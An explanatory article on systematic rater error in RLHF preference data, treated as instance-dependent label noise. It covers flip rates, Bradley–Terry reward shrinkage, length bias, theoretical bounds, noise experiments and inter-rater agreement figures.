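# Systematic rater error in preference data as instance-dependent label noise

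## What does it mean for a preference label to be wrong?

Developers train language models partly on human judgements. A rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, reads a prompt with two answers and says which is better. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair, and the rater's choice is the pair's label. Developers use many thousands of these labels in the later stages of training, which turn a program that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like.

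Some preference labels are wrong. Statisticians call such errors label noise, and most of the theory comes from work on classification, where an item might be a photograph and its label "dog" or "cat". The oldest models assume that every item is equally likely to be mislabeled. This assumption fits preference data poorly, because some comparisons are harder than others and raters can favor an answer for being long or confidently worded even when it isn't better. When the error rate varies from item to item, the noise is instance-dependent.

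### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on preference labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, the developer collects preference pairs and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Other methods have since been developed, notably for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, but labs still use RLHF. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the models whose training relies on RLHF, and Anthropic's 2026 system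 card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

Pan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to reschedule something for 10 a.m. Answer *a* does so, while answer *b* changes the time to 2 p.m. The rater picks *a*. In some interfaces, the rater also records how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers reduce this to a bare choice before they train the reward model. The resulting record consists of a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one.

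The reward model gives each answer a number, r(a) and r(b). To connect these numbers with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an old model of paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give one half, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means making this loss small on average over the dataset:

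loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model already scores *a* above *b* by 2. The correct label then gives a loss of 0.13 and hardly changes the scores. If the rater clicks *b* by mistake, the loss is 2.13, and its slope, which determines how strongly the label shifts the scores, is about seven times as steep and in the wrong direction. One such label does little damage in a large dataset, but if many raters make the same mistake on similar pairs, the reward model learns to score that kind of answer highly and the language model learns to write it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and applies the same loss to the language model itself. An answer's reward is then a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before preference training.

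### Wrong by what standard?

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the rater was right. A label is wrong when it is the opposite of a reference judgement, the verdict that counts as correct for the pair, and the flip rate is the probability that this happens. With photographs, the correct label is seldom in doubt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) contrasts ordinary classification, where the truth is often objective, with preference data, which rest on subjective evaluation. Preference labels are also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other one, so a rater who picks the less mistaken of two false answers has made no error.

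For some pairs, a checkable fact determines which answer is better. If the question is who was president of the United States in 2006, an answer that names George W. Bush is better than one that names somebody else. But if both answers name Bush and one adds the dates of his two terms, a fact-checker would find both correct, and the rater still has to choose. At the other extreme, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which make no factual claims to check.

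An expert can catch more wrong labels than a fact-check can, because an expert can weigh an omission or spot a plausible error that no single look-up would expose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends expert labels, along with fact-checking, for cases where raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, and Pan and colleagues suggest expert audits as a source of clean labels. But expertise can't settle a pair when the better answer depends on what the user wants. In another of Pan and colleagues' examples, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They say that neither criterion dominates universally, yet they stipulate that the "true preference" favours the practical answer. No expert could have discovered that preference, and an expert asked to label such a pair would be applying either personal taste or the developer's policy.

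A third standard is the judgment the same rater would give with enough time, knowledge and checking. This leaves room for taste but still allows a rater to be mistaken. Philosophers call the idea informed preference. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) includes it in a table of possible goals for AI, as what I would want "if I were rational and informed". It also raises the objection that researchers would have to correct the preferences they observe, and someone has to choose the correction. Researchers can at least approximate the informed judgment. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see simulated consequences of following an AI consultant's advice before they judge it. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss what happens in longer, more complicated cases.

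A rater may also have no settled preference for reflection to reveal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They grant that raters probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. They worry about contested value judgements and about words like "helpful", which one rater may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Two raters can then disagree without either being wrong. If a rater has no preference between two answers, there is none for the label to misreport, so "flip rate" has no meaning for that pair.

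Asking raters to look at their labels again is a weak substitute for reflection. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare AI answers and justify their choices. In 200 cases, the answer they were asked to justify was secretly swapped for the one they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant chose a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, when shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". The experiment suggests that a rater's defence of a label is poor evidence that the label is right. It does not prove that these people had no preference, since they saw only one answer when writing their justifications and might have done better with both side by side.

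The statistics work the same way under any of these standards, provided one fixes the standard first, because every flip rate is relative to it. For example, a vote for the empathetic answer is an error if the standard is the developer's policy, but may not be one if the standard is what that rater would say on reflection.

### Flip rates and the transition matrix

Let x stand for a preference pair with its two answers in a fixed order. The true label is 1 if the reference judgement favours the first answer and 0 if it favours the second. Two flip rates then describe how raters treat the pair, ρ₁(x) for the chance of losing a true 1 and ρ₀(x) for the chance of losing a true 0:

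| | Recorded: first answer better (1) | Recorded: second answer better (0) |
|---|---|---|
| **True label 1** | 1 − ρ₁(x) | ρ₁(x) |
| **True label 0** | ρ₀(x) | 1 − ρ₀(x) |

This table is the transition matrix T(x). *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) defines it for any number of classes. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of recording label j when the true label is i and the item is x. Each row sums to one, so with two labels, one entry from each row determines the whole table.

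A recorded 1 can come about in two ways. Either the first answer really is better and the label survives, or the second is better and the label flips. Adding the two gives the identity on which most of the theory rests:

observed probability of 1 = (1 − ρ₁(x)) × true probability of 1 + ρ₀(x) × (1 − true probability of 1)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove it for flip rates that vary freely with the item, and turn it round:

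true probability = (observed probability − ρ₀(x)) / (1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x))

The second form works only if the two rates sum to less than one. If they sum to exactly one, the observed probability equals ρ₀(x) whatever the truth is, so the label carries no information. The second form also requires knowing the rates, which may be impossible to recover from the labels.

If the reference is a fact, the true probability is 0 or 1, but Menon and colleagues also allow values in between and reserve the word "noise" for uncertainty that the labelling process adds. Preferences need these intermediate values. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who would choose one answer over another in 75% of contexts, and accept that training on so weak a preference can be defensible. The Bradley–Terry model also gives the lower-reward answer some chance of being preferred.

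*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this two-stage model to preference pairs. A Bradley–Terry model first produces the label the rater intends, which may then be flipped. Each pair has one flip rate, which is the same whichever answer is better. If the rater intends to choose the first answer with probability 0.75 and the flip rate is 0.1, the recorded label favors that answer with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. On average, then, thirty of every hundred labels favor the second answer, of which 22.5 express a real preference and 7.5 are flips. The recorded label looks the same in both cases. Xu and colleagues attribute flips mostly to outside causes such as distraction, and to tampering with the data. By that standard, the label is clean when an attentive rater chooses a false answer because it sounds right, since the rater intended that choice.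 If the reference is instead the informed verdict, the same label is an error, even though the formula is the same.

### Uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Under uniform noise, every label has the same probability of being flipped. For example, if raters understand every pair but click the wrong button one time in ten, then ρ₁ = ρ₀ = 0.1 for every pair. A thousand labels will contain about a hundred errors, and the error rate will be about the same for easy pairs as for hard ones.

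Under class-conditional noise, the error rate depends on the true label but not on the item. This suits photographs, because people mistake dogs for cats more often than for boats. It suits preference pairs only if "first" and "second" refer to something meaningful, such as position on the screen. Suppose the first answer is the one on the left and raters favor the left, so they miss a better left-hand answer 5% of the time (ρ₁ = 0.05) and a better right-hand answer 20% of the time (ρ₀ = 0.20). If the better answer is on the left in half the pairs, the left answer wins 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 57.5% of the labels. If the dataset then stores the answers in random order without recording their screen positions, both error rates become the average, 12.5%, and the noise looks uniform.

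Instance-dependent noise lets the error rates differ from pair to pair. Suppose raters get the 10 a.m. request wrong 2% of the time and a pair of closely matched summaries wrong 35% of the time. A dataset with equal numbers of each has 18.5% wrong labels overall, the same as under uniform noise at that rate, but about 95% of the errors are in the summaries. This is more realistic, but it replaces the constant rates with functions of the whole prompt and both answers. Menon and colleagues reserve "instance-dependent" for the case where ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) are equal. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) and most later work use it for rates that may also depend on the true label.

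### Difficulty error and directional error

Whether the two rates are equal matters a great deal for preference data. Consider two summaries of the same newspaper report on a council meeting. One leaves out the size of the majority, and the other leaves out the date on which the new rule takes effect. A reader who thought about it would want the date. A rater in a hurry might choose either summary, and would be just as likely to err if the other summary were the better one. This is difficulty error, which grows as two answers get closer in quality and favours neither kind of answer. Menon and colleagues consider it reasonable to model human annotation this way, with more noise on harder items. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses the same assumption in an experiment, flipping labels more often where a reward model gives the two answers similar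 scores. At worst, difficulty error makes either label equally likely, but otherwise most raters still pick the better answer.

Now suppose the question is whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. One answer reads "No, it is far too narrow." The other spends three confident paragraphs on the wall's length and history and concludes that astronauts can spot it easily. The first answer is much better, as a minute's checking would show, but a rater who does not check may well mistake length and confidence for knowledge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists both among the common sources of error in preference data. This kind of error is directional, meaning that it favours answers with some feature whether or not they are better.

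Let label 1 mean that the longer answer is better. Suppose that on pairs like the Great Wall one, raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time when the shorter one is better (ρ₀ = 0.60), and the shorter answer 2% of the time when the longer one is better (ρ₁ = 0.02). In the Great Wall pair the shorter answer is better, so the true probability of label 1 is 0 and the observed probability is 0.60. Most raters choose the worse answer, which makes this a majority-wrong pair.

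A noise model can vary from pair to pair and still miss a bias towards longer answers. Xu and colleagues estimate each pair's flip rate partly from the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between their lengths, reasoning that longer answers tire raters and cause mistakes. This rate can rise when one answer is much longer than the other, but it is the same whether the longer answer is better or worse, so it cannot capture that bias.

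The observed percentage does not show whether raters lean toward the long answer either. Raters choose the long answer 60% of the time on the Great Wall pair, where it is false. They would also choose it 60% of the time on a pair where it is better and difficulty error alone flips 40% of the labels.

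## When can training ignore rater errors, and when do they change what is learned?

Training can ignore rater errors if enough labels still favour the better answer. That depends less on the number of errors than on which answers they favour. If labels favour one answer by 60 to 40, a model trained on them learns that this answer is slightly better, whether raters chose it on merit or only because it is longer.

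### Swapping the two answers

Preference pairs have a symmetry that photographs lack. If one lists the same two answers in the opposite order, the label changes from 1 to 0 although the comparison is the same. The two flip rates change places as well, because missing a better first answer in one listing is the same mistake as missing a better second answer in the other. Write x′ for the pair x with its answers swapped. If raters pay no attention to the order, then

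ρ₁(x) = ρ₀(x′) and ρ₀(x) = ρ₁(x′)

If the noise is class-conditional, ρ₁ and ρ₀ have the same values for every pair, including x′, so they must equal each other. Class-conditional noise is more realistic than uniform noise in ordinary classification, but for preference pairs in random order it reduces to uniform noise with a single flip rate.

Under these equations, the two rates can still differ at a given pair. In the Great Wall example, ρ₀ is 0.60 and ρ₁ is 0.02 when the long answer comes first. When the short answer comes first, the two values swap, but raters still favour the long answer. Describing directional error therefore requires flip rates that depend on both the pair and the true label, which is the most general kind of noise and the hardest to estimate.

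Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a version of the swapping argument. It applies to any score that changes sign when the two answers are swapped, such as the difference between their rewards. If a coin toss decides whether to swap the answers in each pair, along with the label, the average loss stays the same because each pair's loss is unchanged. But the average error rates for the two labels become equal. In their example, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and raters label all of those correctly but mislabel half of the other 20%. After the random swaps, the error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for both labels.

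The paper's example of lopsided noise is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. The lemma does not remove this problem. If GPT-4's answer always comes first, shuffling the positions equalises the average error rates, but every mistake still favours GPT-4, and a reward model can detect GPT-4's style in either position. The proof shows that error rates are equal when averaged over all pairs, but the paper's next result, that a suitable loss will compare reward functions as clean labels would, requires equal rates at each pair. The rates at each pair are equal if an answer's position is unrelated to its content and the raters' only bias is towards a position. Nishimori and colleagues list their assumption that noise does not depend on the instance as a limitation.

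### Equal flip rates

Under difficulty error, both flip rates at a pair have the same value, f(x), and the identity for the observed probability simplifies to

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) × (true probability − ½)

As long as f(x) is below one half, the multiplier is positive, so the observed probability lies on the same side of one half as the true one. A model that learned the observed probabilities perfectly would therefore pick the right winner for every pair. Menon and colleagues prove for classification in general that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones, provided both labels are equally likely to be flipped on any given input and that probability is below one half. This holds even if f(x) is unknown and varies between pairs. For example, raters can get 2% of scheduling requests wrong and 35% of closely matched summaries without changing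 which classifier is best.

No real model learns the observed probabilities perfectly, so it matters how its remaining mistakes carry over to the clean labels. Call a rule's regret the extra share of items it gets wrong compared with the best possible rule, and let ρ_max be the highest flip rate on any item. Menon and colleagues show that

regret on clean labels ≤ regret on noisy labels ÷ (1 − 2ρ_max)

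At a maximum flip rate of 35%, the noise can multiply the regret by 3.3. At 45% the factor is 10, and at 49% it is 50. A single kind of comparison that raters get wrong almost half the time therefore weakens the guarantee for the whole dataset. A second form of the bound reduces this effect by averaging 1/(1 − 2f(x)) over the items, which gives rare items little weight. However, regret on the clean labels may then fall more slowly as training improves.

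Their own experiment shows how much the noise can reduce accuracy when data is limited. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens, after flipping labels more often for the digits that were easiest to confuse. No digit's flip rate exceeded one half, so the best classifier never changed. But the accuracy of a standard linear method on clean test labels fell from 99.6% with almost no flips to 94.5% when 30% of the labels were wrong, 82.6% at 39% and 68.7% at 45%. An algorithm suited to this kind of noise still reached 80.9% at the highest level. Such losses generally occur because noise raises the number of labels needed for learning. At a flip rate of f, it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels to tell whether a probability is above or below one half, which is about 6 times as many at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

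The theorem also assumes a family of models rich enough to contain the best classifier. As Menon and colleagues note, Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that uniform noise can reduce linear classifiers trained with standard losses to nearly random guessing. Zhu and colleagues point out the opposite risk with very flexible models, that a large neural network trained end to end on noisy labels often overfits by memorising the errors. They avoided this by keeping a pretrained image model fixed and training only a linear classifier on its output, with no correction for noise. On photographs in 100 classes with real human labelling errors, this reached 83.2% accuracy, against 73.8% for the best specialised method they compared it with.

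Equal flip rates preserve the choice of winner, but little else. Menon and colleagues show that a true probability above t corresponds to an observed probability above t + f(x)(1 − 2t), where f(x) is the flip rate. This cut-off is independent of the flip rate only at t = ½. Suppose a developer wants to keep only the pairs on which the true probability of preferring one answer is above 80%. The cut-off for the observed probability is 0.74 if the flip rate is 10% and 0.62 if it is 30%, so the developer needs to know the flip rate to set it.

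Rater errors can also change the order of pairs from weak to strong preference. Suppose one pair has a true probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 40%, and another has a true probability of 0.7 and a flip rate of 5%. The observed probabilities are 0.58 and 0.68, so the clearer preference looks like the weaker one. Menon and colleagues prove that noise preserves this order if flip rates are highest where the true probability is near one half and fall as the preference becomes clearer, with a further condition on the difference between the flip rates in the two directions. This pattern is plausible for two summaries of similar quality, but less plausible for two long proofs when one contains a subtle mistake, because many raters will miss the mistake even though there is no doubt which proof is better.

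### Unequal flip rates

When the flip rates are unequal, labels can favour the worse answer even if ρ₁ and ρ₀ sum to less than one. Suppose the longer answer has a 0.4 probability of being better. Raters always choose the long answer when it is better, but they also choose it half the time when the short one is better, so ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₀ = 0.5. They therefore choose the long answer with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, although the short answer is better 60% of the time. If ρ₀ is lowered to 0.4, so that both rates are below one half, raters still choose the long answer 64% of the time.

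More generally, most labels will favour the long answer whenever

true probability > (½ − ρ₀(x)) / (1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x))

If the two rates are equal, the right-hand side is one half. If ρ₀ is 0.20 and ρ₁ is 0.05, it is 0.4, and raters' bias changes the winner only where the true probability lies between 0.4 and 0.5. With the Great Wall rates of 0.60 and 0.02, it is below zero, so the long answer wins even when it is certainly worse. A mild bias therefore changes the winner only on close calls, while a strong one can change it on any pair. Collecting more labels only makes the model more confident in the wrong winner.

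Zhu and colleagues prove that the best classifier stays the same, whatever the true probabilities are, if and only if the flip rates are equal. When the true label is always certain, as it is for a checkable fact, each flip rate only has to be below one half. If confident wording misleads 40% of raters about a fact, most raters still choose the true answer, but on a question of taste the same bias can change which answer most raters choose.

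### What no training method can guarantee

Im and Grigas, and Zhu and colleagues, have asked how well any method could do with nothing but noisy labels. The measure that Zhu and colleagues introduce is relative signal strength, which for two labels is

relative signal strength = (observed probability − ½) / (true probability − ½)

When the flip rates are equal, the signal strength is 1 − 2f(x), so a flip rate of 10% leaves 0.8 of the signal. Negative values count as zero. In the example where 0.4 became 0.7, the general formula gives −2, so the signal strength is zero. The same is true of every pair that most raters get wrong.

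Suppose that a share *e* of pairs may lack signal and that the rest have a signal strength above some fixed level. With two possible labels, any training method's worst-case excess error (regret) on clean labels is at least *e*/2, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labelled pairs grows. This is because the pairs without signal could have received the same labels whichever answer was better. A method that favours one answer on those pairs does badly if the other is better, so the safest policy is to choose at random and be wrong half the time.

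Training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit. Its excess error is at most *e*, again plus a term that shrinks with more labels. If 10% of pairs lack signal, no method can guarantee an excess error below 5 percentage points, and training as if the labels were clean guarantees at most about 10. Its guarantee is weaker because it can get all of those pairs wrong. A learner who knew which pairs lacked signal could guess at random on those and follow the labels on the rest, but Zhu and colleagues call that knowledge unrealistic.

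The share of pairs without signal can be far smaller than the share of wrong labels. In one set of human labels for photographs in ten classes, 40% of the labels were wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that no more than about 4% of the images lacked signal. This is easier with ten classes, because the wrong labels can be spread over nine alternatives, leaving the right label the most common. With preference pairs, every wrong label goes to the only other answer, so the right answer has a much smaller lead when 40% of labels are wrong.

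Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, bound the excess error of training that ignores label noise by three times the largest sum of the two flip rates on any item, plus a term that vanishes with more data. They also prove a worst-case lower bound proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. This is consistent with the result that noise with equal flip rates does no harm in the long run, because Im and Grigas measure only the amount of noise, so their worst case includes noise that always favours the wrong answer. Their upper bound is also loose. It is uninformative once the two rates sum to a third, and a 35% flip rate in both directions gives a sum of 0.7.

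In these theorems, "worst case" means that the learner has only the labels and a limit on how bad the noise is, and that the truth is whatever would make the learner's error largest. Zhu and colleagues say that the bounds hold "without additional assumptions". In the Great Wall case, a developer who somehow knew the two flip rates could put them into the inverse formula from the previous section and get (0.60 − 0.60) / 0.38 = 0, which is the right answer even though most raters were wrong. Any reliable improvement therefore has to come from extra data or an assumption about the raters, not from a better algorithm alone. If the assumption is wrong, correction can introduce errors. For example, a developer who wrongly believed that raters overrate long answers would mark down long answers that deserved to win.

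### The order of answers and the size of rewards

So far the question has been which answer wins. A reward model also learns by how much, and even the mildest noise distorts that. Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an error-free rater chooses the better answer with probability 0.88. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the observed probability is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.65, and the reward gap that corresponds to 0.65 is about 0.63. The model still prefers the better answer, but by less than a third of the true gap. The same calculation for other gaps and flip rates gives:

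| True reward gap | Learned with 10% flips | Learned with 30% flips | Learned with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Label flips shrink large reward gaps the most. With 30% flips, even an answer that every careful rater would choose can lead by no more than 0.85. Because the shrinkage is uneven, multiplying the learned rewards by a constant will not restore the true ones, and the gaps implied by the labels no longer add up. If *a* beats *b* by 2 and *b* beats *c* by 2, then *a* should beat *c* by 4, but with 30% flips the labels imply gaps of 0.63, 0.63 and 0.81. No three scores fit those gaps, so the reward model can only approximate them. In this example, any sensible approximation still ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. But the theorem about the best classifier assumes that a model can fit each pair separately,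 and a reward model cannot, because it scores answers one at a time.

If the flip rate varies between pairs, a small improvement can look larger than a big one. A true gap of 1 with 5% flips is learned as 0.89, which is larger than the gap learned when the true gap is 2 with 30% flips.

How much this shrinkage matters depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Nishimori and colleagues prove that RLHF improves on the starting model if the reward function ranks all answers correctly. They therefore recommend losses that are more robust to random label flips, even though these losses cannot recover the size of the rewards. The usual logistic loss can recover it, but only if the labels are clean. Their theorem does not guarantee that the improvement will be large. RLHF normally penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight β. At the optimum, the odds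 of writing one answer rather than another are the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards. With β = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4, while a gap of 0.63 multiplies them by only 1.9. Lowering β can make up for shrinkage that is the same for every pair, but not for shrinkage that varies between pairs.

### Random flips in practice

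Two experiments from 2024 tested how much random label flips hurt performance, and their results seem to disagree. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained four kinds of reward model, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on four public preference datasets. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs and concluded that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped.

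The figures behind this conclusion are somewhat less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model that drops from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its peak but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards one half as the noise increased, as the arithmetic of shrinking gaps predicts. The predictions became less certain, but most still favoured the same response.

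Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found a much steeper decline. They generated preference labels from the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as correct, so they knew exactly which labels were wrong after adding noise. They then trained a smaller language model with DPO on summarisation and dialogue, and measured its win rate, which is how often its answers scored higher than those of the untrained version. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped somewhat at 45% noise, but training on completely random labels made the model slightly worse.

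The results disagree mostly because the teams tested different flip rates and measured different outcomes. The steep losses begin at about the flip rate where the plateau in the reward-model experiment ends. Between 40% and 50% flips, the factor 1 − 2f falls from 0.2 to zero, which removes all the remaining signal. Accuracy also depends only on which answer scores higher, so shrinking the gap between scores does not affect it, whereas the win rate of a model trained with DPO depends on how far the labels shift the model.

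The data also differ, since Gao and colleagues started from labels that were correct by construction, while the public datasets already contained errors. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30% at random would bring the error rate to 40%. The test labels in those datasets contain errors too, so a reward model that copies a systematic error of the raters can be marked correct for it. Dataset size probably helps explain the plateau. Shen and colleagues found that on datasets such as HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, 10–25% of the pairs were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with all of them. Such datasets therefore have four to ten times as many pairs as that accuracy requires, which is about enough to absorb 30% random flips. Size can't be the whole explanation, since HH-RLHF was also the dataset on which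 one model did worst after flipping, perhaps because its labels were noisier to begin with.

Later experiments mostly fit this account. Wu, whose study of swapped choices is described in the previous section, also trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels flipped. At 10% flips, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was much more sensitive, halving at about 16% flips in the 86-million-parameter model and at about 33% in the 2-billion-parameter model. Bradley–Terry arithmetic predicts halving at 25% for small gaps and at a lower percentage for large ones, so the smaller model behaved roughly as predicted, while the larger model's gap shrank more slowly than predicted. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the benefit declined as the share of flipped labels rose and disappeared at 50%.

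*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on graded preferences and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Accuracy was 84.3% without added noise, 80.4% with 25% random corruption and 75.7% with 50%. The last figure is less surprising than it looks next to the other experiments, because corruption here means replacing a label with an arbitrary one, which is sometimes correct. With two possible labels, replacing half of the labels at random would flip only a quarter of them. When the experimenters replaced every label, accuracy fell to 53.2%, close to guessing.

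Nishimori and colleagues found a gentler decline than the T5 experiment did for a language model trained with DPO. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered its win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on HH-RLHF, and from 60.3% to 55.5% on a dataset with AI-written ratings. But they compared the model's answers with a fixed reference answer instead of the starting model's answers, and the model had first learned to imitate chosen answers. Part of the 84.5% may therefore not depend on the preference labels, and flipping them would not reduce that part.

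Random flips can still greatly reduce accuracy. In the same paper, a small network trained for a hundred passes on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to predict which digit was larger. With the usual logistic loss, flipping 10% of the labels lowered its accuracy from 89.8% to 80.8%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 58.3%. The flips did not change which classifier was best, but a network trained on each wrong label a hundred times has many chances to memorise it.

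### When the flips favour something

Gao and colleagues also compared three types of noise: random flips, errors that become more likely as the true rewards get closer, and errors from adding random amounts to each answer's reward. They found that all three did similar harm at the same rate, and concluded that the rate of noise, not its type, decides how well training works. But none of the three favours a particular kind of answer, such as longer ones, and each leaves the better answer more likely to win on any given pair. The theory of equal flip rates would therefore suggest similar results, and these results are not evidence that directional error is equally mild.

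In a harsher test, Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. This removed nearly all of what the reward model had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu takes this as evidence that errors on ambiguous pairs are especially harmful. They may be, but the experiment does not reproduce difficulty error. A rater who finds two answers hard to tell apart will be wrong up to half the time, whereas Wu reversed the label on every selected pair, making them all majority-wrong pairs. Bounds that depend only on the share of pairs without signal would not predict the difference between the two groups, which must come from how a reward model generalises from one pair to another.

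Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separate the two effects more cleanly. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so the learned weights can be compared with the true ones. In one design the flips are random, and in the other they depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. In the second design, DPO learns weights that point in the wrong direction. Random flips mostly make the learned weights too small, whereas flips tied to a feature add a preference that isn't in the true reward.

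In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on real text from HH-RLHF. They flipped some labels at random in one condition and chose which to flip by answer length in the other, so that shorter answers won more often than they should. Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels, was less accurate on test pairs than ordinary DPO once the length-dependent flips reached 20%. A defence against noise can therefore make matters worse when the errors favour a particular feature of the answers. The accuracy of the paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose preference is easily upset by a small change to the model, declined smoothly. Cho and colleagues tested one small model and built the bias to be consistent and easy to learn from the text. A real bias may be weaker, but a reward model can detect length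 just as easily when the bias comes from raters.

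## How much do raters err, and do they err more on hard comparisons?

Preference datasets don't identify their wrong labels, so researchers have to estimate error indirectly. The most direct test is to count how often raters choose the correct answer to questions with checkable answers, but this works only when a fact determines which answer is better. Comparing raters with an expert measures error only to the extent that the expert is right. Researchers can also show a rater the same pair twice. If the rater picks different answers, at least one of the two labels must be wrong, whatever the reference judgement is. However, this test misses errors that a rater makes consistently, such as those that come from always picking the longer answer.

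Most often, researchers report how often raters agree with each other. Agreement alone does not measure error. If two raters judge a pair independently, each with flip rate f, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − f)² + f² = 1 − 2f(1 − f)

Two raters who err independently agree 82% of the time whether their flip rate is 10% or 90%. Agreement therefore limits the error rate only if one assumes that most raters are right on each pair. On that assumption, 73% agreement implies an error rate between 16% (if every pair has the same flip rate) and 27% (if raters guess on 54% of pairs and never err on the rest).

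### Agreement between raters

OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT was one of the first trained with RLHF to follow instructions. OpenAI found that the people who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites this figure and reports that, for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. The crowd workers were therefore wrong on about 37% of pairs if the researchers were always right, while each group was wrong on about a quarter if both erred independently and equally often.

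Later studies have found similar levels of agreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Their choices matched the original label 59% of the time, and their agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.25. Both α and the related κ are 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the two choices are equally common, an α of 0.25 corresponds to raw agreement of about 62%.

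The 2026 figures for rater agreement depend heavily on the task. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters per pair reached a κ of 0.52 on 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people asked which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, barely more than by guessing. The human evaluators Wang, Zheng and colleagues hired to compare finished models' answers agreed 93% of the time, probably because those answers differed more.

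Some datasets report very high agreement because most of the disagreement was removed first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a κ of 0.89 for about 40,000 comparisons, using a version of κ that penalises large disagreements on a six-point scale more than small ones. Three to five people rated each pair. The team kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. If five raters had only two options, at least three would always agree, even if all five guessed. Choosing the closest three ratings also raises agreement on a six-point scale, though by less.

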